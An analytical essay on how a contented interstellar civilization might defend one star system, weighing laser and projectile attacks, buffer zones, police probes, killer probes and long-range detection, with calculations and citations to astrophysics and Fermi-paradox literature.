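Wiblin says the defender's advantage grows with distance, so it should shrink when the enemy is close. A contented civilization would have neighbours a few light years away, and most of what it cares about might orbit one star on predictable paths. The table compares lasers at the two distances. The last row assumes that the habitat drifts freely after it changes speed.

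| | Attacker in Andromeda (2.5 million light years) | Attacker at a nearby star (5 light years) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the aiming information when the beam arrives | 5 million years | 10 years |
| Width of array needed for a spot 300 km in radius | about 100 million km | about 190 km |
| How far a habitat strays from its predicted place if it changes speed by 10 m/s | about 1.6 trillion km | about 3 million km |

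The last row matters most. The area an attacker has to cover grows with the square of the distance a habitat might have moved, so the same small manoeuvre would force an attacker in Andromeda to cover about 250 billion times as much area as a neighbour. If a neighbour spread the output of a Sun-like star over a circle three million kilometres in radius, everything inside would receive nearly 9,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That would melt the habitat even if it had moved far enough to dodge a narrow beam.

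A planet cannot dodge. From five light years away, an array nine kilometres wide could focus on a spot the size of the Earth. If it emitted the full output of a Sun-like star, it would deliver enough energy to boil away the oceans in ten seconds and break up the planet in a week. Only a neighbour that had surrounded its star with collectors could do this. The collectors would be hard to hide at that distance, but seeing them would not give any warning of a shot.

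The defender's advantage against projectiles survives better, because the ratio between the energy needed to launch one and the energy needed to deflect it doesn't depend on where it came from. But the defender has less time to react. A projectile launched from five light years away at 90% of light speed gives less than seven months' warning, even if the defender sees the launch. Otherwise, the warning depends on how soon the defender's telescopes detect the projectile in flight. Korhonen estimated that sensors as good as the Hubble Space Telescope's might pick up a large probe approaching at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact. A civilization that has prepared for a million years would have far better instruments, spread far from its star, but it would have to keep them running all the time.

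Conquest would still be difficult. Invaders from a nearby star would have to brake in full view of a civilization that could use its star's power against them, and they would have only what they could carry. Wiblin's conclusion that an attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain also still holds. But that loss would deter only attackers who want resources. Wiblin allows an exception for attackers who value destruction for its own sake. The loss also wouldn't deter a frightened neighbour that attacks to remove a future danger, and the pre-emptive argument for claiming systems rests on the same kind of motive.

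### Scattering within one system

Wiblin warns that humanity will be vulnerable for as long as it clusters around a few predictable objects, including a Dyson sphere around the Sun. His remedy doesn't require other stars, because he thinks humans could almost certainly have backups of their civilization on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. There is a small present-day parallel near the Earth, where Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* credits constellations of thousands of satellites with shifting the balance towards defence.

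Scattering habitats more widely protects them better against lasers. An attacker that doesn't know where they are could sweep its beam across the whole region they might occupy, which looks like a disc from a distance. Melting a metre of steel takes about 10^10 joules per square metre. If the attacker delivered that much energy to every part of the disc, using the full output of a star like the Sun, one sweep would take about three weeks for a disc the size of the Earth's orbit, about 50 years for one the size of Neptune's orbit, and about 58,000 years for one 1,000 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. A real sweep would take longer, because lasers would waste much of the power and hulls could be reflective. Habitats could also move from an unswept strip into one the beam had already passed.

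So scattering within one system can restore much of the advantage against lasers, but only if habitats spread well beyond the inner planets. Sunlight at Neptune's distance is 900 times weaker than at the Earth, so the habitats would need fusion. A contented civilization would have plenty of fuel for this. The 10^17 watts of the common-sense utopia would require about 160 kilograms of hydrogen a second, which over five billion years would use about one seventy-fifth of Jupiter's mass. Living so far from its star would be a large loss only for a civilization that wanted ever more power.

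Scattering habitats protects people because the attacker's information is out of date, whether or not the attacker can see them. The civilization as a whole still could not hide, because scattered habitats give off as much waste heat in total as clustered ones, an objection raised in the physics review.

Projectiles are harder to escape, because they can search for habitats as they approach. Suppose the utopia's hundred billion people lived in a billion habitats of a hundred people each. An attacker could launch a one-tonne projectile at each habitat at half the speed of light, using about as much energy as the Sun emits in 36 seconds. Scattering alone would not stop this attack, but it would force the attacker to find and follow a billion separate targets and give the defender a billion places from which to watch and shoot. Nobody knows which side would do better.

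Korhonen argues that an attacker still could not be certain of killing everyone, and that self-contained habitats in the outer reaches of a system could escape a first strike. He calculates that a few thousand survivors, growing at 1% a year, could become seven billion in little more than 700 years.

Scattering cannot protect the planet itself. The common-sense utopia includes restored nature, and forests and oceans cannot move to randomised orbits. If the contented civilization cares mainly that its people survive, scattering them around its own star gives it most of the safety it could get against a neighbour of similar strength. But if it wants its living planet to last, it has reason to care who settles the nearest stars, because a neighbour with the power output of a star could destroy the planet without warning.

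## How much safety does a buffer zone of nearby systems buy?

A civilization that worries about who settles the nearest stars could try to control the region around its own. It could build armed settlements there, each with its own people and factories. It could instead put an automated station with a few lasers in each system to keep watch. Or it could keep the whole region empty, by agreement with its neighbours or by threatening to destroy anything built there.

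Armed settlements could fight without help from home, but they could also turn on it. An empty zone creates no new powers, but nobody is there to see or stop an intruder. Light stations fall in between. All three are meant to provide time and distance, and we can work out how much.

### How much warning

Suppose the outposts form a sphere R light years from home, and an attacker flies past one of them at a fraction b of the speed of light. The outpost sends an alarm, which reaches home R years later. The attacker needs R/b years to cover the same distance. Home therefore gets a warning of

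R/b − R = R(1/b − 1) years.

| Attacker's speed (share of light speed) | Outposts 10 light years out | Outposts 100 light years out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | 100 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| 0.99 | 37 days | 1 year |

These figures assume that home would not have seen the attacker on its own. An outpost's alarm cannot reach home before the attacker's own light does, so the outpost helps only because it is closer. From a tenth of a light year away, it would see the attacker 10,000 times brighter than a telescope at home would from 10 light years. An unarmed probe could do this as well as an armed station.

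The table also assumes that the attacker passes right beside an outpost. If it passes d light years away and the outpost notices it only then, the warning is d years shorter. A random point in this part of the galaxy is about four light years from the nearest star system. Outposts confined to star systems 10 light years out would therefore often give no warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed, unless they could spot it long before it passed. The civilization could fill the gaps with stations in open space. If each station covered everything within a light year, the civilization would need at least 400 stations at 10 light years, or 40,000 at 100.

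No arrangement of outposts can give warning of a laser beam.

### The number of systems

Astronomers have a nearly complete list of the Sun's closest neighbours. Reylé, Jardine and colleagues listed 339 systems within 10 parsecs (32.6 light years) in *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (2021), and 336 in a 2023 update with the same title. That is about one system for every 430 cubic light years, so the number within R light years is roughly R³/100. A zone with a radius of 10 light years contains about 10 systems, and one with a radius of 100 light years contains about 9,800. The cubic rule holds until the zone is as thick as the galaxy's disc, around 1,000 light years.

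Warning time grows in proportion to the buffer's radius, so doubling the warning means holding eight times as many systems. Raising a projectile's speed from 50% to 90% of light speed takes about eight times as much energy and cuts the warning time to a ninth. To restore it, the defender would have to move its outposts nine times further out and hold 729 times as many systems. Ten years of warning takes about 10 systems against an attacker moving at half the speed of light, about 7,100 at 90%, and more than nine million at 99%.

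The defender can't save much by leaving dim stars out of its buffer zone. About three fifths of the stars and brown dwarfs in the 2021 census by Reylé and colleagues are M stars, which are faint. The nearest, Proxima Centauri, gives off less than 0.2% as much light as the Sun. But if a hostile civilization collected all of that light and aimed it at the Earth, the light could boil away the oceans in under two hours. Reylé and colleagues also say most stars have at least one planet, so a self-replicating probe would find material to mine almost anywhere.

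Launching probes to all these systems would take little energy. The larger problem is having to run and trust so many settlements. Suppose each armed settlement has a one in 10,000 chance per millennium of turning against its founders. This would happen about once every million years with 10 settlements, and about once every thousand years with 9,800.

We can turn this into a rough best size for the zone. If each light year of radius adds the same amount of safety, a, and the cost of the systems is cR³, the net gain is

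aR − cR³,

which is greatest when R = √(a/3c). If warning became four times as valuable, the best radius would only double. A faster rival would make the best zone smaller, because each light year of radius would then add less warning. Against an attacker moving at 90% of light speed instead of 50%, the best radius would be a third as large.

### Distance, depth and spare copies

Pushing the nearest possible enemy further away protects habitats that can move, but does little for a planet. A neighbour five light years away with a Sun-like star could light every place a habitat might have moved to with nearly 9,000 times the sunlight the Earth receives. From 100 light years, its information about the habitat's position would be 20 times older and it would have to cover 400 times the area, so the light would be only about 22 times as strong as sunlight at the Earth, which a mirrored hull could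 survive. A planet moves predictably, however, so the attacker could do just as much damage to it from 100 light years by focusing the beam with an array about 180 kilometres wide, instead of the nine needed at five light years.

On Earth, a deep territory wears down an invader, who has to cross it while the defenders fall back and regroup. According to *Colder Wars*, defenders can't do that in space. A projectile flies past the outer systems without touching them, so they absorb none of the attack unless the attacker chooses to target them too. An attacker that feared retaliation might have to target them all. If it had a 99.9% chance of destroying each of a thousand armed systems, and the chances were independent, it would have a 63% chance of failing to destroy at least one. That risk could deter it, but if it attacked anyway, the home system would almost certainly be destroyed.

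An invasion fleet is different, because it might stop at an outer system to build up its strength. Occupying the outer systems denies it a base but spreads the defenders thin. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024), in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, model fights between civilizations with equations that F. W. Lanchester devised for battles. Each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of its enemies. When the two sides are equally effective, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays constant, so concentrating forces is an advantage. Suppose 500 ships attack a defender that has 1,000 equally good ones, with 100 at each of ten outposts. The attackers can beat the outposts one at a time and still have 387 ships. If the defender had kept all 1,000 together, it would have won with 866 left. The equations are crude, and they describe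 battles rather than bombardment, but outposts light years apart would find it especially hard to combine their forces.

Settled systems can also serve as backup copies of the civilization. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) proved that, if the risks to the copies are independent and survivors quickly replace lost copies, the number of copies needs to grow only as fast as the logarithm of time to give a chance of lasting forever.

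For example, suppose each system has a 1% chance of ruin per century. The civilization starts with two systems and adds another each time the number of centuries gains a digit, so it has three from the tenth century and four from the hundredth. Its chance of ever losing everything is about one in a thousand. After five billion years, when the Sun leaves its present phase, it would have nine systems, and the eight other than its home system could all be within about 10 light years.

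Those numbers depend on the risks being independent, and in a war they wouldn't be. Sandberg and Armstrong expect that dangers common to all the copies would eventually dominate, and note that a large collection of backups might become a tempting target. A rival that could destroy one of nine neighbouring systems could probably destroy all nine. Even if the chance of that were only one in a million each century, the civilization would almost certainly not last another five billion years. A few nearby settlements would therefore protect it very well against accidents but poorly against a powerful enemy.

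### Stopping an attacker on the way

An outpost 10 light years away could also try to intercept a projectile. At 90% of light speed, the projectile would take 11 years to get from there to the Earth, so giving it a sideways speed of two centimetres a second would make it miss. But it would also have 11 years to steer back, and would need only an equally small push to do so. The outpost would therefore have to wreck the projectile's sensors or thrusters.

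An outpost would struggle to hit a projectile with a beam unless the projectile passed close by. If the outpost were one light year from the projectile's path, its aim would rely on information two years out of date by the time the beam arrived, and the projectile could dodge by making small random changes of course, just as a habitat could. An outpost might be most useful for telling the telescopes at home exactly where to look, so that the home lasers could start firing earlier. It could also record where the projectile came from, which a victim caught by surprise might never learn.

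### No passes to block

Interstellar space has no bottleneck like a mountain pass, which a few soldiers can hold because the enemy has to come through it. *Colder Wars* describes every system as open to surprise attack from several directions. About 2,300 systems lie within four light years of a sphere 100 light years in radius, and an attacker could fly between any of them. Outposts four light years apart also could not help one another quickly, because a call for help would take four years to arrive and a ship sent at half the speed of light would take another eight.

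Each outpost also becomes something to defend. To give settlements 10 light years out the same warning as home, the civilization would need outposts at 20 light years, and the zone would contain 78 systems. Protecting those would take it to 30 light years and 264 systems. Empires on Earth have faced the same pressure to protect their buffer zones with more buffer zones. A civilization could avoid this by treating the outer stations as expendable. That is easy with a machine that took almost no resources to launch, but much harder with a settlement of millions of people, so light stations suit a contented civilization better than armed settlements, even though each station is weaker.

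Stars move relative to one another, so the systems in a buffer zone would change over time. Simulations by Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, described in Nautilus, include this motion, which carries settlements through the galaxy. According to the 2023 census, nearby stars drift across our sky by an average of 1.3 arcseconds a year, which corresponds to roughly 40 kilometres a second. At that speed, a star crosses 10 light years in about 75,000 years. Outposts would drift out of the zone, and a new system would enter a zone 10 light years in radius about every 10,000 years, or one 100 light years in radius about once a century. A civilization planning for a billion years would have to keep rebuilding its buffer, and some of the arriving stars might already have inhabitants.

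### Keeping the zone empty

An empty zone avoids most of these problems because it has no garrisons to lose, no settlers who might change sides, and no forward bases to frighten the neighbours. It still provides distance, as long as everyone stays out.

A civilization that relied on force to keep others out would react slowly. If someone settled a system 50 light years from home, light from the settlement would take 50 years to reach home, and a projectile sent back at half the speed of light would take another 100. In those 150 years, a replicator that copied itself every 10 years could have 33,000 descendants. The threat of force would be quite credible against a replicator that took 500 years to make one copy.

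An agreement would face the same delay and would bind only those who signed it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubts that anyone could enforce property rights in unsettled systems, given the limits on travel speed. In his model, whoever lands first gets the system. He also finds that colonists try more kinds of site as good ones become scarce, so an empty zone would become more attractive as its surroundings filled up.

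Empty zones might also form without anyone planning them. In *Galactic Colonization and Competition in a Young Galactic Disk*, Turner (1985) argued that interactions between colonizing civilizations would probably keep them from ever filling the galaxy, even if they were common. He based this on ecologists' population equations, which he thought would apply to a very wide range of behaviour. Hanson lists the idea among possible explanations for why aliens haven't visited Earth, which might lie in an "empty border zone between civilizations". Hanson's own model also produces large quiet regions, but it does so because colonists hurry on towards the frontier and leave resources unused behind them. An empty region is therefore weak evidence that anyone is guarding it.

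A contented civilization that arose in a border zone would have distance from its neighbours without any effort of its own. But it would have no influence over how long the zone lasted, and if it put stations in nearby systems, the powers on either side might see them as an intrusion.

Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer's simulation shows how a small civilization might survive in the gaps left by a larger one. They scattered 200 habitable planets over a flat disc and used equations to model each one's population, environment and technology. A planet that is advanced and populous enough sends colonists to its nearest neighbour, up to a fixed number of times. If the target already has inhabitants, the Lanchester combat equations determine who keeps it. When each planet could found about three colonies or more, a single civilization could spread across the whole galaxy, but many of its colonies then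 died out, leaving large gaps. It kept nearly the whole galaxy only when the number of attempts was unlimited.

In Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer's simulation, two civilizations that started at about the same time each ended up with roughly half the galaxy. When one started earlier, it sometimes wiped out the younger one and sometimes left it a few planets. When the younger one survived, it was because the older one had stalled. Its planets had used up their colonization attempts, had no free neighbours, or kept sending colonists to places where they died. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer take this to support the idea that large civilizations leave small ones alone for lack of interest. But the simulated civilizations have no interests, and stop expanding only because of limits built into the model. None of them keeps a region empty on purpose, so the simulation can't test whether a deliberate buffer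 would work.

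## Can nearby systems be denied to rivals without settling them?

Force sent from home would often arrive too late to keep the surrounding systems empty, so the civilization needs something already in place there, but not necessarily a settlement. A machine could guard a system and leave everything else there alone. More drastically, the civilization could remove the materials a newcomer would build with, or kill the life from which a rival might evolve.

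### Police probes

Armstrong and Sandberg proposed police probes first for use against a civilization's own fugitives, who might outrun pursuit or leave en masse in more directions than the authorities could follow. Probes already stationed at every star wouldn't have to chase them, because a fugitive craft carries almost nothing and has to stop at some star to build. Armstrong and Sandberg leave open how a probe would stop the builders. It could destroy the craft on arrival or take apart whatever the craft made. Otherwise it would do nothing, and they think that with the right backup strategy the probes could stay in place indefinitely.

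A civilization that cared only about its own neighbourhood, and had faster ships than the fugitives, could wait to send most of its police until after the fugitives had left. If the fugitives left at half the speed of light and the police followed ten years later at 80%, the police would arrive first at any system more than 13 light years away. Only the 20 or so systems closer than that would need guards in advance. If the fugitives travelled at 80% and the police at 99%, with the same delay, that distance would be 42 light years, and more than 700 systems would need guards in advance.

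Slow guards need even less energy than Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes. Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of light speed has about 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, or about nine hours of the sunlight falling on a square kilometre near the Earth. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would provide enough for every system within 100 light years. His probes are for science and preserving knowledge, not for policing. Each successful one builds only two or three more, and the home civilization can switch any of them off. A police force would need that switch too, but it is also a weakness, because the order would take a century to reach a probe 100 light years away, and a rival that learned the code could shut down the whole force by radio.

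A police probe stops others from building in a system, but it can't stop a projectile that flies straight through towards the home system, or fugitives who live on comets between the stars.

### Outbuilding a newcomer

A guard might not need weapons if it could outbuild anyone who arrived. A commenter on *Hidden universal expansion*, a forum post by Armstrong on why expanding aliens might conceal themselves, argued that a small self-replicating probe would win in an empty system or against a primitive civilization, but would be no trouble to inhabitants with nearly mature technology. On this view, holding a system mostly requires getting established first, perhaps with only "a couple thousand tons" of observatories and industry, which would be enough to outbuild any later probe. The Sun's asteroid belt has about a million billion times that mass, so a system like ours would still look untouched.

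Suppose the base weighs 2,000 tonnes and the newcomer is one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicators. The base is 67 million times heavier, or 26 doublings ahead. If both grow at the same rate, that ratio stays the same. If the newcomer doubles twice as fast, it catches up only after the base has doubled 26 times, when each would weigh as much as an asteroid five kilometres across.

But the base's lead over a 500-tonne replicator is only two doublings, and five such replicators arriving together would outweigh the base from the start. A base this small could hold a system against fugitives, beginners and stray probes, but not against a rival's serious expedition.

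Finding a rival's probe early matters more than outgrowing it. To stop from half the speed of light, a 35-tonne fission probe must release about as much energy as 600 megatons of TNT, which observatories in the system would probably notice. A probe that braked with a magnetic sail, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention but leave out of their design, would be much harder to notice. Once it had landed, a 30-gram machine could be on any of more than a million asteroids.

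### How long a guard would last

Probes could spread through the whole galaxy in 24 generations of copying, according to *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022). But guarding a system for a billion years would take a million generations if the base there had to rebuild itself every thousand years.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that errors grow uncontrollably in any self-replicating system whose components have limited accuracy. Slightly faulty machines build faultier ones until the line breaks down. He thinks that even the best design eventually fails this way because resources and lifespans are finite, so each civilization would have only a small sphere of probes around it. That would be enough for a civilization that wants only one star system, but it would want the sphere to last.

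Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, is much more optimistic about copying. He points out that the world's computers copy and refresh enormous amounts of data with almost no undetected errors. A human body also goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, about 100,000 times the number of copies needed to put a probe at every star, and many people never get cancer. The comparison suits explorers better than guards, because a line of cells in one body goes through thousands of generations, not the million that guards would need. But a machine can check each copy against a stored blueprint, which would stop design errors from accumulating. That would not help if the checking tools had themselves become inaccurate through wear, and Kowald's argument is about imperfect components.

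A safeguard against police probes replicating out of control would also shorten their service. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* summarises a proposal by the space engineer Alex Ellery to give replicators a copying limit like the one in animal cells, with a counter that destroys the machine's memory when it runs out. A base limited to 50 copies, one every thousand years, would last 50,000 years, and then the home civilization would have to send another.

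Police probes are also easier to hunt than explorers. Wiley addresses the worry that mutant probes would prey on others by noting that explorers travel outwards at full speed, while predators would also have to stop to copy themselves. A police probe stays in place, so a predator could take its time reaching it.

### Removing the raw material

If a system had no building material left, nobody would have to guard it. Anyone who needed local material would be unable to settle there for nearly as long as the star lasted, because planets would not form again.

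Removing a system's raw material would be hard because a replicator needs so little. One asteroid a kilometre wide contains about a billion tonnes, enough for half a million 2,000-tonne bases, so removing 99% of the asteroids would hardly hinder anyone. The civilization would also have to deal with moons, planets and comets, and new comets would keep falling in from the system's outer reaches. The scientist and novelist David Brin suggests in *Xenology* that people living in space might smash a planet like the Earth by arranging collisions, to get at its material. That would be a disaster for the planet's inhabitants, but a replicator would find the rubble easier to mine than the planet. The civilization would have to move the material into the star or out of the system. If it used the material instead, it would be settling the system.

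The table compares the energy needed for several ways of denying systems to others. The last column shows how long the common-sense utopia would take to supply that energy from its 10^17 watts. The figures assume no losses and probes that travel at 1% of light speed and carry fuel for braking.

| Task | Energy (joules) | Time at the utopia's full power |
|---|---|---|
| Send a 10-kilogram probe to each of 10,000 systems | 5.8 × 10^17 | 6 seconds |
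| Send a 500-tonne replicator to each of 10,000 systems | 2.9 × 10^22 | 3 days |
| Drop one asteroid belt like the Sun's into its star | 3.9 × 10^23 | 46 days |
| Boil away the oceans of one Earth-like planet | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1,100 years |
| Drop one Earth-like planet into its star | 2.7 × 10^33 | 840 million years |

A civilization that used its star's full output could drop the planet into the star it orbits in about 80 days. But it would need a lot of machinery in the target system, and a small part of that machinery could be used to guard the system instead.

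### Scorched earth

A retreating army sometimes burns the fields so that invaders can't live off them. Another commenter under *Hidden universal expansion* called this the most effective defence because it works however strong the enemy is. In the commenter's view, invaders want either to gain resources or to remove a future competitor, and a defender who can ruin its own resources while doing some damage takes away both reasons to invade.

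One person objected that invading a future competitor so that it ruins itself is a good way to remove it. Another asked what would happen if a defender committed to scorched earth met an attacker committed to extortion, and compared this to Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A strong commitment to extortion could defeat a weak commitment to destruction, so this person expected both outcomes across many such conflicts.

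The objection about competitors holds against a frightened attacker, which is the kind a contented civilization has most reason to expect.

The threat is also weak because the contented civilization values only its home, so ruining that home to spite an invader would destroy everything it cares about.

A civilization that wants only one star system gets nothing from its buffer zone except safety. It would lose little by wrecking the systems there, so a rival should find a threat to do so believable. But a rival that needs only one asteroid may not care. The threat would work best against a rival that wanted something fragile in those systems, such as a living planet or a finished industrial base.

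### Probes that kill young civilizations

The science fiction writer Fred Saberhagen imagined Berserkers, machines that destroy life wherever they find it. Brin describes a variant by Gregory Benford in which a paranoid species fills the galaxy with self-replicating probes that home in on a new species' radio signals with powerful bombs. In a 1983 paper, Brin took the idea seriously as an explanation for why we haven't detected aliens. According to *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecture summary of that paper, the idea fits all the facts even if only one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic, and it doesn't require life to be rare or aliens to dislike travel.

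Also in 1983, Sagan and Newman replied to Tipler's claim that the absence of self-replicating probes shows that nobody is out there. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts their calculation that the unchecked descendants of one probe could convert the entire mass of the galaxy into copies within two million years. Starting from one kilogram, that takes about 140 doublings, or one every 14,000 years. They concluded that any species intelligent enough to build such probes would see the danger and refrain. *First in, last out* (Berezin, 2018) reports that they also expected such species to try to destroy any that did not.

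A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) tentatively took this idea further. In this scenario, an unambitious civilization finds a harmless self-replicating probe entering its system and decides that the probe's descendants will eventually mutate into killers. It sends out hunters, designed to mutate very slowly, which destroy the probes and the people who made them. Its neighbours cannot tell these hunters from Berserkers, even though the civilization never wanted more territory.

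Armstrong and Sandberg think their results make deadly probes less likely. If one civilization can easily put a probe at every star, deadly probes would miss almost nobody, yet humans are still here and live in no special place. Our survival is the strongest evidence against probes already in our system, which would have detected our first radio broadcasts within hours, about a century ago. A probe 50 light years away would receive the signal 50 years later, and a weapon moving at half the speed of light would take another 100 years to arrive, so our survival so far is no evidence against probes stationed that far away.

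Berezin thinks the first species to spread would wipe out the others without meaning to, as a construction crew demolishes an anthill. A species that wants only one star has little reason to build in other species' systems, but its replicators might do so if they escaped its control.

### Would a standoff between hunters last?

Several suspicious civilizations might each leave hidden hunters among the stars, ready to destroy anything that began to grow. Sandberg and Armstrong's conference poster *Hunters in the dark* (2013) treated deadly probes as a problem in game theory. Hanson argues in *Beware General Visible Prey* (2015) that an equilibrium of hidden hunters is unstable, because hunters that seem to control a large enough volume can try switching to rapid growth. Some attempts will fail, but once one has succeeded well enough, the other hunters have little chance of stopping it.

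The number of hunters needed to prevent this depends on how much space a breakout requires. Suppose rival hunters are scattered at random, with an average of n in each system. The chance that a group of k neighbouring systems contains none of them is e^(−nk). If there are N places to try, at least one such gap is likely unless n is greater than about

ln(N)/k.

With 10,000 places to try, the standoff needs about nine hunters per system if one unguarded system is enough for a breakout, but only about one per system if a breakout requires ten neighbouring systems. Neither number would be hard to supply. Time is a bigger problem, because rivals would always be tempted to try. If somebody tried once every thousand years, with a one in a thousand chance of success each time, a breakout would happen after about a million years on average.

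A contented civilization would itself have no use for rapid growth, but it could rely on the standoff only if every other owner of hunters were equally contented and their machines stayed that way.

### Is there any reason to kill?

Most moral and legal accounts of self-defence allow killing only when the danger is real and nothing milder would remove it. Sterilizing a living planet meets neither condition. Nobody there has threatened anyone, and perhaps nobody ever will. A guard in the system could also wait without much risk, since a species that has just discovered radio is a long way from launching starships.

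How bad it would be to sterilize a planet depends on what lives there. If it has animals, sterilizing it kills vast numbers of creatures that may be able to suffer. If it has only microbes, the objection is that minds might have evolved from them, and philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to prevent someone from ever existing. Brin, in a passage that Science Frontiers reprints, hoped that some long-lived culture might have taught later ones to respect "the hidden potential of life". A civilization that values restored nature at home would find it hard to treat living worlds elsewhere as worthless.

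Police probes can also do harm. A species that evolved in a guarded system could not leave, which would be a heavy loss unless one star were enough for it. But it would still be alive, and the probes' owners could later decide to let it leave.

Exterminating potential rivals would also have to be repeated. Brin guesses that life on Earth took about three billion years to become complex enough for intelligence to evolve. After the dinosaurs died out, small mammals evolved into humans in only about 65 million years. A civilization that killed only a planet's most advanced species might have to do so again some 75 times before a star like the Sun left its present phase. Killing everything, including the microbes, would prevent new rivals from evolving there for much longer, but any probe that arrived could still use the asteroids, so the system would still need a guard. Brin thinks that merely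 settling a planet usually prevents native intelligence from evolving, unless the settlers leave large areas wild.

Expanding civilizations also have a reason to keep young civilizations alive. In *Non-Grabby Legacies* (2021), Hanson argues that expanding civilizations will badly want to know what other expanders are like before they meet any, and that the few young civilizations they find will be some of their only evidence. He thinks they would make substantial sacrifices to preserve them, unless they could learn the same things in some less pleasant way. A civilization that expands only for defence would value this evidence even more, because its policy depends entirely on guesses about other civilizations.

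Guards take so little energy that saving effort is not a reason to destroy, but haste could be. If somebody is already building 50 light years away, a laser beam could reach them 50 years after the civilization fires, while a police probe at half the speed of light would take 100 years. A civilization that had sent guards early would seldom be in that position.

Distrust of its own machines is a more lasting motive for a civilization to sterilize nearby planets instead of guarding them. Guards would have to stay loyal for hundreds of millions of years, so it might prefer to sterilize the planets once and avoid having to supervise guards indefinitely. But if it used self-replicating hunters for this, it would have to trust them as much as it would guards, and hunters that turned on their makers would already be equipped to sterilize a planet.

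## Could a civilization stay home and rely on watching and deterrence?

A civilization that trusts neither guards nor hunters could leave the neighbouring systems alone and defend itself from home. It would watch for attackers and try to stop whatever they sent, and if that failed, a hidden force would strike back. It could start by watching with telescopes around its own star, which would disturb nobody.

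### What telescopes at home would miss

Korhonen's estimate of 12 to 24 hours' warning is for Daedalus, a 1970s design for an uncrewed fusion-powered starship, whose infrared glow Hubble might detect at 10 to 20 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 12% of light speed, the craft would hit with the energy of about 145 gigatons of TNT, 22 times the world's nuclear stockpile. The glow would take one to three hours to reach the Earth, so the warning would be closer to 10 to 20 hours. A craft built as a weapon would probably be harder to see.

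The table gives Korhonen's energies for each tonne of projectile, with the warning time for two distances at which telescopes might first see it.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy of one tonne (gigatons of TNT) | Warning if seen at 15 astronomical units | Warning if seen at one light year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.107 | 19 hours | 9 years |
| 25% | 0.709 | 6 hours | 3 years |
| 50% | 3.33 | 2 hours | 1 year |
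| 75% | 11 | 42 minutes | 4 months |
| 99% | 130.8 | 76 seconds | 4 days |

Much smaller objects are also dangerous. A 150-gram ball at 87% of light speed would hit with about three megatons. (*Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* puts it at 36, which seems to be a slip in the arithmetic.)

The distance at which a telescope can detect a given object grows roughly in proportion to the width of its mirror. Hubble's 2.4-metre mirror would have to be about 10 kilometres wide to see Daedalus from a light year away. A civilization with the utopia's 10^17 watts could probably build one that size, and it would give seven years' warning instead of less than a day. Wiblin's defenders go further and build interferometers, groups of telescopes that work as one, spread over light years. Spreading the telescopes out sharpens the image, but collecting more light takes more mirror area.

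An attacker could blacken its projectile with soot, as Gwern suggests in *Colder Wars*. Soot would hide reflected light but not heat, and the thin gas between the stars would heat a fast projectile. If the gas has a tenth of an atom per cubic centimetre, the projectile's front would settle at around −180°C at 12% of the speed of light, near room temperature at 50%, and at about 400°C at 90%. Slower projectiles are therefore harder to see, but they give the defender more time.

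Reflected light would mainly help a defender detect large craft. Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada (2012), in *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers*, calculated that a mirror flying straight at the Earth would look about 250 times brighter at 60% of light speed than at rest, and 130,000 times brighter at 90%. But their example is a sail 1,000 kilometres in radius. A projectile two metres across has a trillionth of that area, and an attacker would not make it reflective. Speed is a more useful clue for a defender. According to the paper, the fastest natural bodies astronomers have measured move at about 0.5% of light speed, so anything above 3% is almost certainly artificial. The one exception it mentions is a planet flung out by a massive black hole, which could in rare cases reach 10%.

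Engines might reveal an attacker earlier. According to *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022), ships driven by fusion explosions might give off flashes of X-rays, and a plume could look brighter if the ship were heading towards the observer at close to light speed. A projectile thrown by a launcher at home has no plume. Craft that brake with a magnetic sail might also be detectable, since *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) lists the radio-like cyclotron radiation from such sails among the possible signs of fast travel. Gram-sized spy craft might escape notice until they arrived. If they ran into the Earth's atmosphere, they would look like centimetre-wide meteors, according to *Observational Signatures of Sub-Relativistic Meteors* (2020), which proposes a worldwide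 network of about 600 detectors to catch fast meteors.

### Sentinels in other systems

Telescopes at home can detect a neighbour surrounding its star with collectors, but no telescope of reasonable size could detect a 2,000-tonne base on an asteroid ten light years away. To find a rival while it is still small, the civilization needs instruments in the same system as the rival.

The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested in 1960 that aliens might stay home and watch other worlds remotely. As *Looking for Lurkers* (2019) describes his "sentinel hypothesis", they would leave intelligent monitoring devices near the worlds of evolving species. The devices would report home for ages and perhaps make contact once those species had radio or spaceflight. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) adds that Bracewell imagined many probes, each as cheap as possible, with at least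 human-level intelligence in a computer the size of a human head.

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane predicts that a civilization content with its own star system would still send out probes, but without establishing widespread colonies. He expects an advanced civilization to recycle, mine around its own star and keep a stable population, so it would have little use for other stars' materials. It would still care about survival and information, and other civilizations are both the worst threat to its survival and the richest source of information.

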